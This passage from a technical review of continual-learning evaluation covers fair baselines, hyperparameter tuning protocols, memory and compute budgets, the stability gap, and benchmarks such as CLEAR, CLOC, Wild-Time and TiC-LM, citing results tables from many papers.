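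Random features can also lower accuracy. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (2026) compares several ways of expanding pretrained features. On ImageNet-R in steps of five classes, RanPAC, which uses a purely random expansion, scored 83.67 percent, compared with 75.35 for a simple classifier without the expansion. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them, RanPAC scored 48.56 percent and the simple classifier scored 68.93. The paper's own method, which uses the data to guide the choice of random features, scored 84.61 percent on ImageNet-R, less than a point above RanPAC.

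### What a simple method's win proves

If a method lacks some ability and still scores as high as joint training, the test doesn't require that ability. GDumb does this on Split MNIST with 4,400 stored images, even though it does no training between tests, so that setup doesn't require continual learning. RanDumb does it on class-incremental Split MNIST without ever learning features, so that version doesn't require a network that can learn new features without ruining old ones. Farquhar and Gal treat the class-incremental version as a toy baseline. Penalty methods still fail on it, but a high score is no longer strong evidence that a method is good.

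When a simple method wins but scores well below joint training, the benchmark still has room for improvement, and the rival methods are making poor use of the data they see. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, GDumb scored 61.3 percent and the best rival 49.3, but neither is close to what a network can learn from the whole dataset. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues offer another explanation for such results, that the rules are too tight. If a network may see each image only once and store almost nothing, it may have no chance to learn good features, so random features win. A researcher can check this by allowing more passes over the data. If trained features then overtake random ones, the restriction was responsible.

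Neither kind of win shows that the specialized methods are useless. BiC beats GDumb by nearly 19 points on CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, which is good evidence that BiC learns something from images it can't store. A new method should aim for this kind of lead, which a paper can report only if it tests the simple method too.

The choice of simple methods depends on the rules of the application. Fine-tuning with two or three optimizers and a tuned L2 penalty both suit almost any setting. If the system may store old data, the comparison should include plain replay and GDumb, with the same storage limit as the new method. If it may not, the comparison should include a linear classifier on random features, or on frozen pretrained features if the new method starts from a pretrained network. If one of these simple methods comes within run-to-run variation of joint training, the researcher will learn more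 from a harder test than from a better method.

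## Fixing the rules for tuning, memory, compute and measurement

A comparison with simple methods is fair only if every method follows the same rules. Papers on Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST often don't specify how long a method may train, how much it may store, how researchers tune it or when they test it. Any of these choices can change a score by more than 1.35 points, the gap between the best and worst of the ten methods compared earlier on multi-headed Split MNIST.

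### Tuning with data from the future

Nearly every method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the penalty strength $\lambda$ in EWC. Researchers usually choose them by grid search over the whole sequence. They train on all the tasks with each candidate value and keep the one with the best final average accuracy on validation data from every task.

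A deployed learner can't do this. A Mars rover on its first kind of soil has no data from the fifth, so it can't check which penalty will have worked best by then, and it can't go through the sequence again with another value. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) considers a workaround in which the system trains one network per candidate value side by side and picks the best at the end. But this takes a lot of extra memory, and the system would also have to keep validation data from every earlier task without ever training on it.

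An experiment by Hsu and colleagues gives an idea of how much this foresight helps. They built a task-incremental sequence of 78 two-class tasks, with no class repeated, from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained two small networks of about 300,000 weights each and tried a range of penalty strengths for SI and for online EWC, which keeps one running set of importance values instead of one per task. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task.

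| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Online EWC, best setting | 82.06 | 79.63 |
| Online EWC, worst setting | 61.06 | 54.61 |
| SI, best setting | 80.52 | 77.95 |
| SI, worst setting | 66.33 | 51.87 |
| Fine-tuning with Adagrad, untuned | 77.85 | 73.51 |
| Fine-tuning with Adam | 58.05 | 60.70 |

In the fully connected network, online EWC beats Adagrad by 4 points at its best setting and loses to it by 17 at its worst. In the convolutional network, the worst settings of both penalties do worse than Adam with no protection. The worst score depends on how wide the search was, so it isn't a property of the method. But when $\lambda$ has to be guessed, the score could fall anywhere in this range, and a paper that reports only the best setting hides that risk.

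The search range matters too. The usual range would have missed the much stronger penalties that van de Ven and Tolias needed for EWC on multi-headed Split MNIST. On the same version of the test, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, searched for $\lambda$ between $10^4$ and $10^7$ and chose $10^6$, while Farquhar and Gal used 10. Researchers calculate the importance values in different ways, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, and it isn't safe to copy a $\lambda$ from another paper.

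### Tuning on the first tasks or on another dataset

A more realistic protocol is to tune hyperparameters on the first few tasks only and keep the chosen values for the rest of the stream. Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues proposed this in 2019 for streams that the learner sees once. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues did something similar in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), reserving the first 5 percent of a stream of 39 million photographs for tuning.

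Tuning a penalty method takes at least two tasks. During the first task there are no old weights to protect, so EWC's penalty is zero and every $\lambda$ gives the same score. Split MNIST has only five tasks, so tuning on two leaves three for the real test. Permuted MNIST avoids this problem because a researcher can generate as many extra pixel orderings as needed. But its tasks are all equally difficult, so settings that suit the first few will probably suit the rest, which isn't guaranteed in a real stream.

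Lee and colleagues tested how much the realistic protocol lowers accuracy. They tuned five replay methods on sequences made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and CORe50, a dataset of everyday objects, once over the whole sequence and once on the first task alone. They also tried three ways of choosing new settings for every task. Tuning on the first task takes much less compute. For DER++, one of the five methods, they had 90 combinations of settings to try, so a full search on a ten-task sequence requires training on 900 tasks before the final run, compared with 90 for a first-task search.

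Tuning on the first task alone did almost as well as tuning on the whole sequence. On average, it scored 0.62 points lower in class-incremental experiments and 0.91 points lower in task-incremental ones. In a harder version, with 20 tasks of unequal size, the average gap was 0.39 points. The settings still mattered, since only a few of DER++'s combinations came close to the best score. Some individual gaps were also larger than the averages. On class-incremental Tiny ImageNet, DER++ scored 39.89 percent after tuning on the whole sequence and 35.98 percent after tuning on the first task.

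Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers have no good reason to use the unrealistic search on these benchmarks. They warn that tuning on the first task will fail if that task is a poor guide to later ones. This didn't happen in their experiments, but it might on more realistic streams. We can learn little about EWC or SI from their result, because all five methods they tested replay stored images.

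Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, point out that many researchers tune and test on the same classes, and some tune directly on the test data. A good score might then mean only that the settings suit those particular classes. Cha and Cho propose a two-phase protocol. In the first phase, the researcher tries 30 random combinations of settings on one dataset, each with five class orders, for 150 runs per method. In the second, the researcher applies the best combination, unchanged, to a different dataset with the same number of tasks and classes.

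They ran more than 8,000 experiments this way. In one, they tuned the methods on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on 100 other ImageNet classes. On the tuning classes, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the new classes, three of the newest methods (FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO) did worse than older ones such as BiC and PODNet, and BEEF's training failed entirely for some random seeds. DER, a 2021 method unrelated to DER++, did well on both sets of classes. Among methods that start from pretrained networks, the newer EASE often scored below RanPAC, although RanPAC was unstable on some streams.

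The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues measured how much a given method's performance drops when it has less data to tune on, and found that the drop was small. Cha and Cho checked whether methods rank the same on a different dataset, and found that they often don't. Cha and Cho's protocol takes very little compute on MNIST. A researcher can tune on Fashion-MNIST, split into five tasks of two classes, and then run Split MNIST once per random seed with the chosen settings.

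### How long to train on each task

Fine-tuning scores vary widely between papers, even though fine-tuning has no penalty to tune. On task-incremental Split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias report 87.19 percent and Hsu and colleagues report 93.46 percent, using the same network size, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. Chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap, since the scores are averages over 20 and 10 runs respectively.

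One possible cause is the length of training. One pass over a task's 12,000 or so images in batches of 128 takes about 94 steps. Hsu and colleagues trained for four passes, or about 375 steps per task. Van de Ven and Tolias trained for 2,000 steps per task, or about 21 passes. The network can easily tell two digits apart after a few hundred steps, and each further step on the new task can disturb the weights that the old tasks rely on.

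Permuted MNIST provides a rough check on whether training length alone explains the difference in scores. Hsu and colleagues trained for about 4,690 steps per task and van de Ven and Tolias for 5,000, again with the same network, optimizer and learning rate. Fine-tuning in the task-incremental version still scored 93.42 percent in one paper and 81.79 percent in the other. So something besides training length must matter on Permuted MNIST, and it may matter on Split MNIST too.

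Several differences in setup may explain why results vary between papers. Hsu and colleagues normalized the pixel values, while van de Ven and Tolias used the raw values. Hsu and colleagues also never reset the optimizer between tasks, and on Split MNIST they padded the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32. They report that starting the output heads at random values gave a much better baseline than starting them at zero, as Zenke and colleagues had done.

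These details affect how good a new method looks. EWC beat fine-tuning by 11.5 points in van de Ven and Tolias's experiments and by 4.2 in Hsu and colleagues', although EWC's own score differed by less than a point between the two. EWC's apparent benefit therefore differed mostly because the fine-tuning baselines scored differently. Researchers should run fine-tuning in their own code at several training lengths and choose the length for each method by the same rule.

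Papers should report training steps as well as epochs (passes over the data), because the number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size. Farquhar and Gal trained VCL on Split MNIST for 120 epochs, 30 times as many as the four Hsu and colleagues used, but this came to only 120 steps because each batch contained the task's whole training set.

### Turning a penalty into stored images

Penalty methods don't store old data, but they do use memory. Online EWC keeps two extra numbers for every weight, its importance and its old value. Hsu and colleagues worked out how many images would fit in the same space. Their network for Split MNIST had 1,024 inputs, one for each pixel of the padded image, and two hidden layers of 400 units. Leaving out the small output layer, the number of images is

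$$\frac{2\times(1024\times 400 + 400\times 400)}{1024} = \frac{1{,}139{,}200}{1024} \approx 1{,}100$$

This assumes 32 bits per pixel, the same as for a weight. At 8 bits, which is enough for MNIST's gray levels, about 4,400 images fit. In the earlier comparison, switching to 8 bits raised replay's class-incremental accuracy from 90.78 to 95.59 percent, cutting errors by about half. Online EWC scored 19.77 percent with the same amount of memory.

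The original version of EWC needs even more memory. By the fifth task of Split MNIST, it holds four sets of these numbers, which take up as much memory as 17,800 MNIST images at 8 bits per pixel, or nearly a third of the training set.

The number of images that fit in the memory online EWC uses depends on the network and the image size. A ResNet-50, a common network for photographs, has about 25 million weights, so online EWC would need roughly 200 megabytes. That is enough for about 1,300 uncompressed color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 0.1 percent of the 1.2 million training images in the standard version of ImageNet. On MNIST, the same calculation gives 7 percent of the training set. A memory-matched comparison on MNIST therefore makes replay look better than it would with larger networks and images.

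Two methods that use the same amount of memory can carry different risks, since a hospital may be free to keep a table of weights but not a patient's scan. Where the law allows storage, it is usually cheap. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) estimate that storing all of CLEAR, a large continual learning dataset, costs at most 6 cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about 100 dollars. They argue that continual learning research has limited the wrong resource by restricting memory instead of compute.

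### Putting a limit on compute

Farquhar and Gal had already proposed including training time in the evaluation, in a test they call Timed Split MNIST. The researcher runs each method with many different settings and plots each run's accuracy against the time it took, so that readers see the trade-off between the two instead of just the most accurate run. Farquhar and Gal compared VCL with VGR, which trains on generated images of old digits, on the same graphics card.

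On the class-incremental version, VCL with a small store of old images took about 7 minutes. The full VGR run took about 52 minutes, including 34 to train the generators, and reached 96 percent accuracy. A shortened run with fewer generated images took 10 minutes and still reached 90 percent, better than VCL. No setting made VCL accurate or VGR really fast. On the multi-headed version, however, VCL was accurate and also ran faster than VGR.

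Clock time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so the number of images processed is often easier to compare. The two replay experiments on Split MNIST described earlier differ in this number. Hsu and colleagues kept the batch at 128 images, old and new together, so replay processed no more images than fine-tuning did. Van de Ven and Tolias added 128 generated images to 128 new ones, which doubled the number of images processed per step, and they also had to train the generator.

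Prabhu and colleagues fixed the amount of computation in advance. New data arrive in a series of steps, and every method may perform the same number of training iterations at each step. Methods may store everything they have seen, but the budget is too small to train on all of it. In one experiment, the network started with 1.2 million stored images and received 60,000 more at each of 20 steps. The budget was 400 iterations of 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images per step. By the fifth step there were 1.5 million stored images, so the network could train on at most 40 percent of them before the next step.

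The baseline in this experiment trained on a random sample of all the stored data. None of the other methods tested beat it, including several forms of distillation, several rules for choosing which images to replay, and several corrections to the output layer. The gap grew as the budget shrank, and the result held when the number of steps increased from 20 to 200. Training just the last layer could match the baseline, but only with a strong pretrained network.

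Some researchers see GDumb as a product of evaluations that put no limit on compute. A per-step budget would count every retraining along the way, which the timing in the GDumb paper left out.

The budget in Prabhu and colleagues' setup still gives every method time to finish before the next data arrive. Ghunaim and colleagues instead use a real-time evaluation, in which data arrive at a fixed rate and a slow method has to skip some of them. They assume that a simple replay method, which trains on 128 new and 128 stored images per step, just keeps up. A method that needs three times as much computation can therefore train on only one of every three batches, and it has to make predictions with an outdated model while each update runs.

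They tested this on CLOC, the stream of 39 million photographs mentioned above, in which the network has to identify which of 712 locations each picture comes from. The photographs arrive in the order people took them. The table gives each method's computation relative to simple replay and its average accuracy in percent on incoming images, with 40,000 stored images.

| Method | Relative computation | Accuracy |
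|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | 20.27 |
| ACE (replay with a modified loss) | 1 | 19.42 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 18.69 |
| RWalk (a weight penalty) | 2 | 16.07 |
| PoLRS (adapts the learning rate) | 3 | 13.59 |
| MIR (selects which images to replay) | 2.5 | 11.89 |
| GSS (selects which images to store) | 6 | 9.10 |

The more compute a method needs, the lower its accuracy tends to be. Ghunaim and colleagues also slowed the stream down until each method could train on every image, as it might if a company bought more hardware. RWalk then beat simple replay. But when they let replay use its idle time for extra training steps, it beat every method again, leading PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

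These results come from large streams of photographs with plenty of storage, and they don't show that the method that uses the least compute always performs best. In class-incremental experiments without pretrained networks, Cha and Cho found that DER was the most accurate method and also took relatively little time to train. But DER's network grows with every task, which an evaluation that limits only training time would miss, so evaluations should also report the size of the final model.

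### Testing between task switches

The accuracy matrix described at the start has one row per task because researchers usually test a network only when it finishes learning each task. De Lange and colleagues instead tested after every training step. They found that when a new task begins, accuracy on old tasks drops sharply and then recovers, often before the usual test at the end of the task. They call this the stability gap.

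On class-incremental Split MNIST, they trained a network with replay and a store of 2,000 images. For each old task they recorded the lowest accuracy at any test after the network had learned it, and averaged these minimums over the old tasks. The result depended on how often they tested:

| Tested every | Average minimum accuracy on old tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 73.0 |
| 10 steps | 77.4 |
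| 100 steps | 91.3 |
| 1,000 steps | 91.3 |

The last two rows are what a conventional evaluation would see. To combine the minimum with the ability to learn, they define worst-case accuracy after $k$ tasks as

$$\text{WC-ACC} = \frac{1}{k}\,A_k + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\text{min-ACC}$$

where $A_k$ is the accuracy on the newest task and min-ACC is the average minimum from the table. On Split MNIST with five tasks, the worst-case accuracy was 77.7 percent when they tested at every step and 92.3 percent when they tested every 100 steps. The gap was more dramatic on photographs. When the network saw each image only once, it finished Split CIFAR-10 with an average accuracy of 41.8 percent, but accuracy on every old task had dropped to zero at some point along the way.

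The explanation is similar to the one for EWC's weak penalty early in a task. At the end of a task, a replay network fits its stored images almost perfectly, so they produce almost no gradient. New images then produce large gradients, which alone determine the first few weight updates. These updates damage performance on the old tasks and raise the loss on the stored images, which only then start to pull the weights back. Replay therefore works partly by relearning old tasks after the network has begun to forget them.

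EWC, SI and LwF exert no restraining force at the start of each task, and De Lange and colleagues found the stability gap in all three, even on the easy multi-headed version of Split MNIST. GEM had a larger gap than plain replay. Storing every image the network had seen shrank the gap but didn't remove it. Methods that freeze a separate part of the network for each task can't have the gap, because nothing they learned earlier changes.

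The gap also depends on how different the tasks are. De Lange and colleagues trained on three versions of MNIST, each rotated further than the last. Raising the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but it lowered average minimum accuracy from 94.3 to 69.2 percent. Someone looking only at the final score would conclude that larger changes do little harm.

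Whether the gap matters depends on how people use the system. If a company trains a copy of its model in the background and swaps it in after training, users never see the temporary drop. A rover or medical system that keeps making decisions while it learns makes some of them during the drop. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls some of the incoming data could trigger a drop on purpose.

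Testing at every step takes a lot of compute, but a smaller test set reduces it. De Lange and colleagues found that 1,000 test images per task gave nearly the same results as the full test set, while 100 were too noisy. They also found that training images give a usable estimate if a system has no test data to spare. Testing less often is riskier. On Split CIFAR-10, tests every 100 steps missed one task's drop to zero in two of five runs. Since the drop comes right after a switch, a sensible compromise is to test at every step for the first hundred or so steps of each task and less often after that.

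### Accuracy on incoming data

All the measures so far test how well a network remembers. A system that filters social media posts also has to cope with whatever people post next. The natural measure of this is accuracy on new data before the network trains on them. At each step, the network predicts labels for the incoming batch, the evaluator compares them with the true labels, and then the network trains on the batch. The average over the stream is called average online accuracy, which is the measure in Ghunaim and colleagues' table above. It differs from training accuracy because the network hasn't yet learned from the images when it predicts their labels.

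A network that forgets every earlier task can still have high online accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network with no protection against forgetting sees the Split MNIST images once, in batches of 128, and has to choose among all ten digits. It gets the first 10 of the 94 batches in each task entirely wrong because it has never seen those digits, and then classifies 98 percent of the remaining images correctly. Its online accuracy is about 88 percent, but its final average accuracy is only about 20 percent, as is usual for fine-tuning. A network that learns slowly but forgets nothing could have low online accuracy and high final accuracy.

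Whether online accuracy or accuracy on old tasks should count for more depends on whether old situations come back. Forgetting does no harm if the rover never returns to its first kind of soil, but if it does return, only a test on old tasks will reveal the problem in advance. Ghunaim and colleagues set aside 1 percent of their stream to measure retention. On Split MNIST, the ordinary test set already serves that purpose. Online accuracy takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to make a prediction for each training image before it can learn from it.

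## Choosing data that changes the way real data does

In Split MNIST and Permuted MNIST, the experimenter decides whether earlier tasks come back. They never do during training, but the final score includes all of them. Real data changes because of events outside the experiment, such as phones replacing cameras or a hospital adopting a new treatment.

### Splitting a harder dataset

The most common fix for the MNIST tests keeps the recipe and replaces the pictures, as in Split Fashion-MNIST, Split CIFAR and Split ImageNet.

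Photographs remove the ceiling effect described earlier. GDumb and RanDumb both did about as well as joint training on MNIST but fell far short of it on CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST adds less difficulty, and Farquhar and Gal found that methods ranked the same on it as on the digits.

However, moving from digits to photographs does not expose EWC's weakness if the model still receives the task label at test time. EWC's lead over fine-tuning was about as large on Split CIFAR-100 as on Split MNIST when the model received the label, and it almost vanished on both without it.

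That is a good reason to fix the design first, as Farquhar and Gal's five requirements were meant to do. But some weaknesses show up only on harder data. Generative replay did well on class-incremental Split MNIST and collapsed on Split CIFAR-100, and changing the scenario on MNIST would not have revealed that. Since MNIST runs take so little compute, it makes sense to settle the design there and then move to photographs before deciding which method is better.

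A stream with a better design and harder pictures still consists of neat blocks. Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, call this the default scenario. It has a few tasks with separate classes, the boundaries are abrupt and usually known, and earlier tasks never return. They warn that methods can come to depend on these regularities. During the second task, for example, no picture belongs to a class from the first, so a method could penalize predictions of first-task classes more heavily than other mistakes. This would hurt its performance if old classes reappeared.

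*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) reviews what the standard benchmarks specify and leave open. Researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with anything from 2 to 50 classes per task and usually group the classes at random, so two papers may not have trained on the same sequence. Random grouping also leaves the similarity between tasks unknown, and that similarity can decide how much a network forgets. But Korte and colleagues defend synthetic splits because they take little compute, are reproducible and hold many factors fixed. Much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting comes from these splits.

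### What splitting and shuffling leave out

Real change is often gradual. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) shows that between 2004 and 2014 the things people called a camera came to include phones. No single day marks that change, so someone has to choose the boundaries at which EWC computes its importance values and researchers test for forgetting.

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested how much that choice matters. They used 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech university internet provider to train a small network to forecast the next ten minutes for 100 internet addresses. They cut the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the model and the training budget fixed. The table gives average squared error multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

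| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

EWC is the worst of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the best with 44-day tasks. Fine-tuning hardly forgets with 30-day tasks (0.11 on the same scale) but forgets a lot with 44-day tasks (5.71). Filat and colleagues rescaled the values within each task, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the order of methods within each column isn't affected. The results don't include run-to-run variation, so the small gaps in the first two columns may be noise. The gap of more than three points in the last column is less likely to be noise.

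Filat and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. It moves each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between tasks change. The 44-day cut was the most robust by this measure but produced by far the highest errors. The check can detect arbitrary boundaries, but it doesn't predict how hard a stream will be.

Korte and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. They trained one network to imitate a second network whose weights moved slowly along a fixed path, and cut the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks with the same 10,000 examples in total. With finer cuts, the network kept more of what resembled the last task and lost more of what didn't. Reversing the task order reversed the pattern of what it kept. A researcher with a continuous stream should therefore score each method under several ways of cutting the stream into tasks. For a method that ignores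 boundaries during training, this needs no extra training runs, because only the forgetting score depends on the cut.

Classes in real data also come and go. *Lifelong Wandering* (2022) describes an agent that moves through rooms such as kitchens and bedrooms, where a type of object may appear, vanish or persist from one room to the next. Only some examples have labels, and the model updates on one example at a time. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that when an agent chooses its own actions, its data also depend on its behavior. A Mars rover that avoids loose soil collects few pictures of it, so it may never correct a false belief about it. A recorded stream can't test this, because the same data arrive whatever the model does.

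On Split MNIST, every digit has about the same number of examples, and each example arrives with its correct label. In a hospital, patients with common illnesses far outnumber those with rare ones, and nobody knows on the day of discharge whether a patient will be back within 15 days. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) studies late labels on several large streams. One of them, Google Landmarks, has 430,000 photographs in 10,788 classes, or about 40 per class, compared with about 7,000 per digit in MNIST.

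### Outputs that aren't classes

Many methods also assume that the answer is one class from a list. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, use facial expressions as a counterexample. A common system describes a face by 12 muscle regions, each active or inactive. If every combination counts as a class, there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ classes, and with 32 regions there would be 4.3 billion. iCaRL, a well-known replay method, stores the examples whose average is closest to the average of their class, but most of the 4.3 billion classes would have no examples to average.

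The second example is a robot arm that must stay on the surface of a sphere to avoid collisions. At best, EWC's penalty keeps the network's outputs close to the old ones, so a small change in the weights could still move the arm off the sphere and make it hit something.

Engineers often need to predict a number, such as the drag of a car body, rather than a class. Samuel and Ahmed (2025), in *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems*, trained a network on four batches of car designs with steadily higher drag. After the last batch, the network predicted drag values only in the range of the last two batches, even for cars from the first two. Samuel and Ahmed also built nine benchmarks from five datasets of cars, ships and aircraft. In several of them, replay performed nearly as well as retraining on all the data and cut training time by nearly half.

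Most of these benchmarks divide the data by ranges of values, as class-incremental learning divides it by class, so they have the same sudden boundaries. A design office is unlikely to produce all its low-drag cars before its high-drag ones. Samuel and Ahmed's second scenario, in which the kind of design changes over time, is probably closer to practice.

### Collections with real changes

Several benchmarks use data that changes because the world changed, or at least because it was recorded in separate sessions. Wild-Time is a group of five datasets with dates attached. The table compares it with the synthetic tests and three other streams, largely following Korte and colleagues' review.

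| Benchmark | How the data change | Order of training | Task boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Suddenly, to new classes | One block per task | Given |
| Permuted MNIST | Suddenly, to new pixel orderings | One block per task | Given |
| CORe50 | Suddenly, between sessions with the same objects | Shuffled batches | Marked by batch |
| CLEAR | Gradually, within the same classes | By period, with repeated passes | Imposed by dividing up the years |
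| CLOC | Not specified | By date, in one pass | None |
| Wild-Time | Gradually | Depends on the protocol | Dates only |

CORe50 is more realistic than the synthetic tests but less realistic than the other datasets. It contains photographs of everyday objects, and later batches can show known objects under new conditions. A method that does well on CORe50 can cope with a new background, which Permuted MNIST cannot test. However, the changes are abrupt, and Lin and colleagues object that the people who collected the images deliberately changed the lighting and background.

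### CLEAR

Lin and colleagues built CLEAR from 7.8 million photographs that people uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, between 2004 and 2014. They sorted the photographs by upload date and divided them into 11 groups of equal size. For ten of the groups, they labeled 3,300 images in 11 classes, such as computers, buses and soccer, plus a background class. An existing image-and-text model found candidates for each class, and crowd workers removed the mistakes.

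The classes stay the same throughout, so the test is domain-incremental. Lin and colleagues scored it in two ways. In the conventional protocol, they trained on 70 percent of each period's data and tested on the rest. In their streaming protocol, they trained on all of a period's labeled images and tested on the next period, as happens when a company deploys a model. The table gives accuracy in percent for a network trained from scratch.

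| Method | Same period (conventional) | Earlier periods (conventional) | Next period (streaming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 75.5 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| SI | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| LwF | 77.8 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

The method in the fine-tuning row trains only on stored images, but the store always holds those from the newest period, so this amounts to ordinary fine-tuning.

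GDumb falls far behind on CLEAR because it starts from scratch each time, while the other methods build on what they learned in earlier periods. Accumulated knowledge gave no such advantage on Split MNIST. But the network barely forgets on CLEAR. Fine-tuning does as well on earlier periods as on the current one, and EWC and SI gain almost nothing over it. CLEAR is therefore useful for testing how well methods learn from gradual change, but it is a weak test of whether they prevent forgetting.

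The data in CLEAR changes only mildly over time. Under the conventional protocol, accuracy is about two points lower on the next period than on the current one. A classifier trained on the first period, using pretrained features, scored about 90 percent on that period and 82 percent on the last. The real change may have been larger, because Lin and colleagues kept the photographs that best matched each class description and dropped ambiguous ones.

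Pretraining mattered more than the choice of method. Lin and colleagues trained a feature extractor on 700,000 unlabeled photographs from the earliest period, then trained only a linear classifier on its features. Fine-tuning that classifier reached 91.1 percent accuracy on the next period, and the best specialized methods reached 91.4 percent.

### CLOC

CLOC, which Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced in 2021, is the stream that Ghunaim and colleagues used for their real-time evaluation. It comes from the same Flickr collection but is not divided into tasks. The model has to name the region where each photograph was taken.

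Joint training on shuffled data isn't a useful upper bound here, because a model that keeps learning as the photographs arrive can do better. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), joint training reaches only 10 to 20 percent accuracy on held-out photographs because the stream changes so much. The paper's method almost doubled the best previous average online accuracy, both with a frozen pretrained network and with one trained from scratch.

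Some of that accuracy may arise because people tend to upload many pictures from one trip together. If ten photographs from Lisbon arrive in a row, a model that always repeats the last correct answer gets nine of them right without using the images. The original protocol limits this by scoring only the first new album in each batch, as *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) explains. The protocol also reserves the first 5 percent of the stream for pretraining. Many later papers score every photograph, so their results aren't comparable with the original ones. The dataset is also shrinking. When the transformer researchers downloaded CLOC, they couldn't retrieve or decode about 5 percent of the images.

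### Wild-Time

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) collects five datasets that span several years and defines six prediction problems on them. The main protocol trains on all data from before a chosen date and tests on all data from after it. A second protocol updates the model at each date and tests it on the next few dates. The paper compares continual learning methods with ordinary training, which shuffles together all the data from before the split date.

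The table gives average performance after the split date. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for deaths in hospital, which use the area under the ROC curve. On that measure, guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking of patients by risk scores 100.

| Problem | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning | EWC | SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook photographs | 79.50 | 81.98 | 80.07 | 78.70 |
| Land use in satellite images | 54.07 | 44.25 | 44.02 | 44.25 |
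| Return to hospital within 15 days | 61.33 | 62.19 | 66.40 | 62.60 |
| Deaths in hospital | 72.89 | 63.37 | 62.07 | 61.76 |
| Topics of news headlines | 70.42 | 69.59 | 69.42 | 70.46 |
| Fields of scientific preprints | 45.94 | 50.31 | 50.40 | 50.21 |

All six problems get harder over time. Models trained in the ordinary way scored 97.99 percent on yearbook photographs from the training years and 79.50 percent on later ones. No method closed the gap consistently. Training in date order helped on the preprints, where recent papers are the best guide to the next ones, but did much worse on satellite images and on predicting hospital deaths.

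EWC scored within two points of fine-tuning on five of the six problems. Its four-point lead on hospital returns may be partly due to chance, since Yao and colleagues ran each method only three times and scores on that problem varied by several points between runs. However, Wild-Time's main test uses only data from after the training period, so it doesn't measure whether EWC forgot less about earlier years.

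### TiC-LM

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) builds a much larger stream from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It gives a language model 114 snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on a total of 220 or 440 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 110 billion from the first snapshot and the rest split equally among the later ones. Li and colleagues chose hyperparameters on the first ten snapshots only.

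They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the text it has to predict. For each snapshot, they took the logarithm of the tested model's perplexity and subtracted the logarithm of a reference model's perplexity. The reference model was trained from scratch on 220 billion tokens from all the snapshots together. A score of 0.082 means the tested model's perplexity was about 8.5 percent higher than the reference model's, and a negative score means it was lower. The table gives results for 440 billion tokens.

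| Method | Newest snapshot | Earlier snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training, no protection | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| The same, with a shrinking learning rate | −0.002 | 0.058 |
| LwF | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| EWC | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| Replay, half of each training budget | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay with a shrinking learning rate | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 |

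LwF has no effect here. EWC reduces forgetting by about a third, but gradually lowering the learning rate reduces it almost as much and interferes less with new learning. Replay prevents most of the forgetting. Combined with a decreasing learning rate, it performs about as well on earlier snapshots as periodic retraining does, and better on new ones, with 2.6 times less training.

Continual training compares less favorably with retraining when both use the same number of tokens. With 220 billion tokens, the best replay runs were still about 0.02 behind the reference model on earlier snapshots. Li and colleagues didn't count the extra computation that EWC and LwF need or the storage that replay needs. They also used perplexity to test how up to date the models were, because accuracy-based tests were too noisy.

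### Whether rankings carry over

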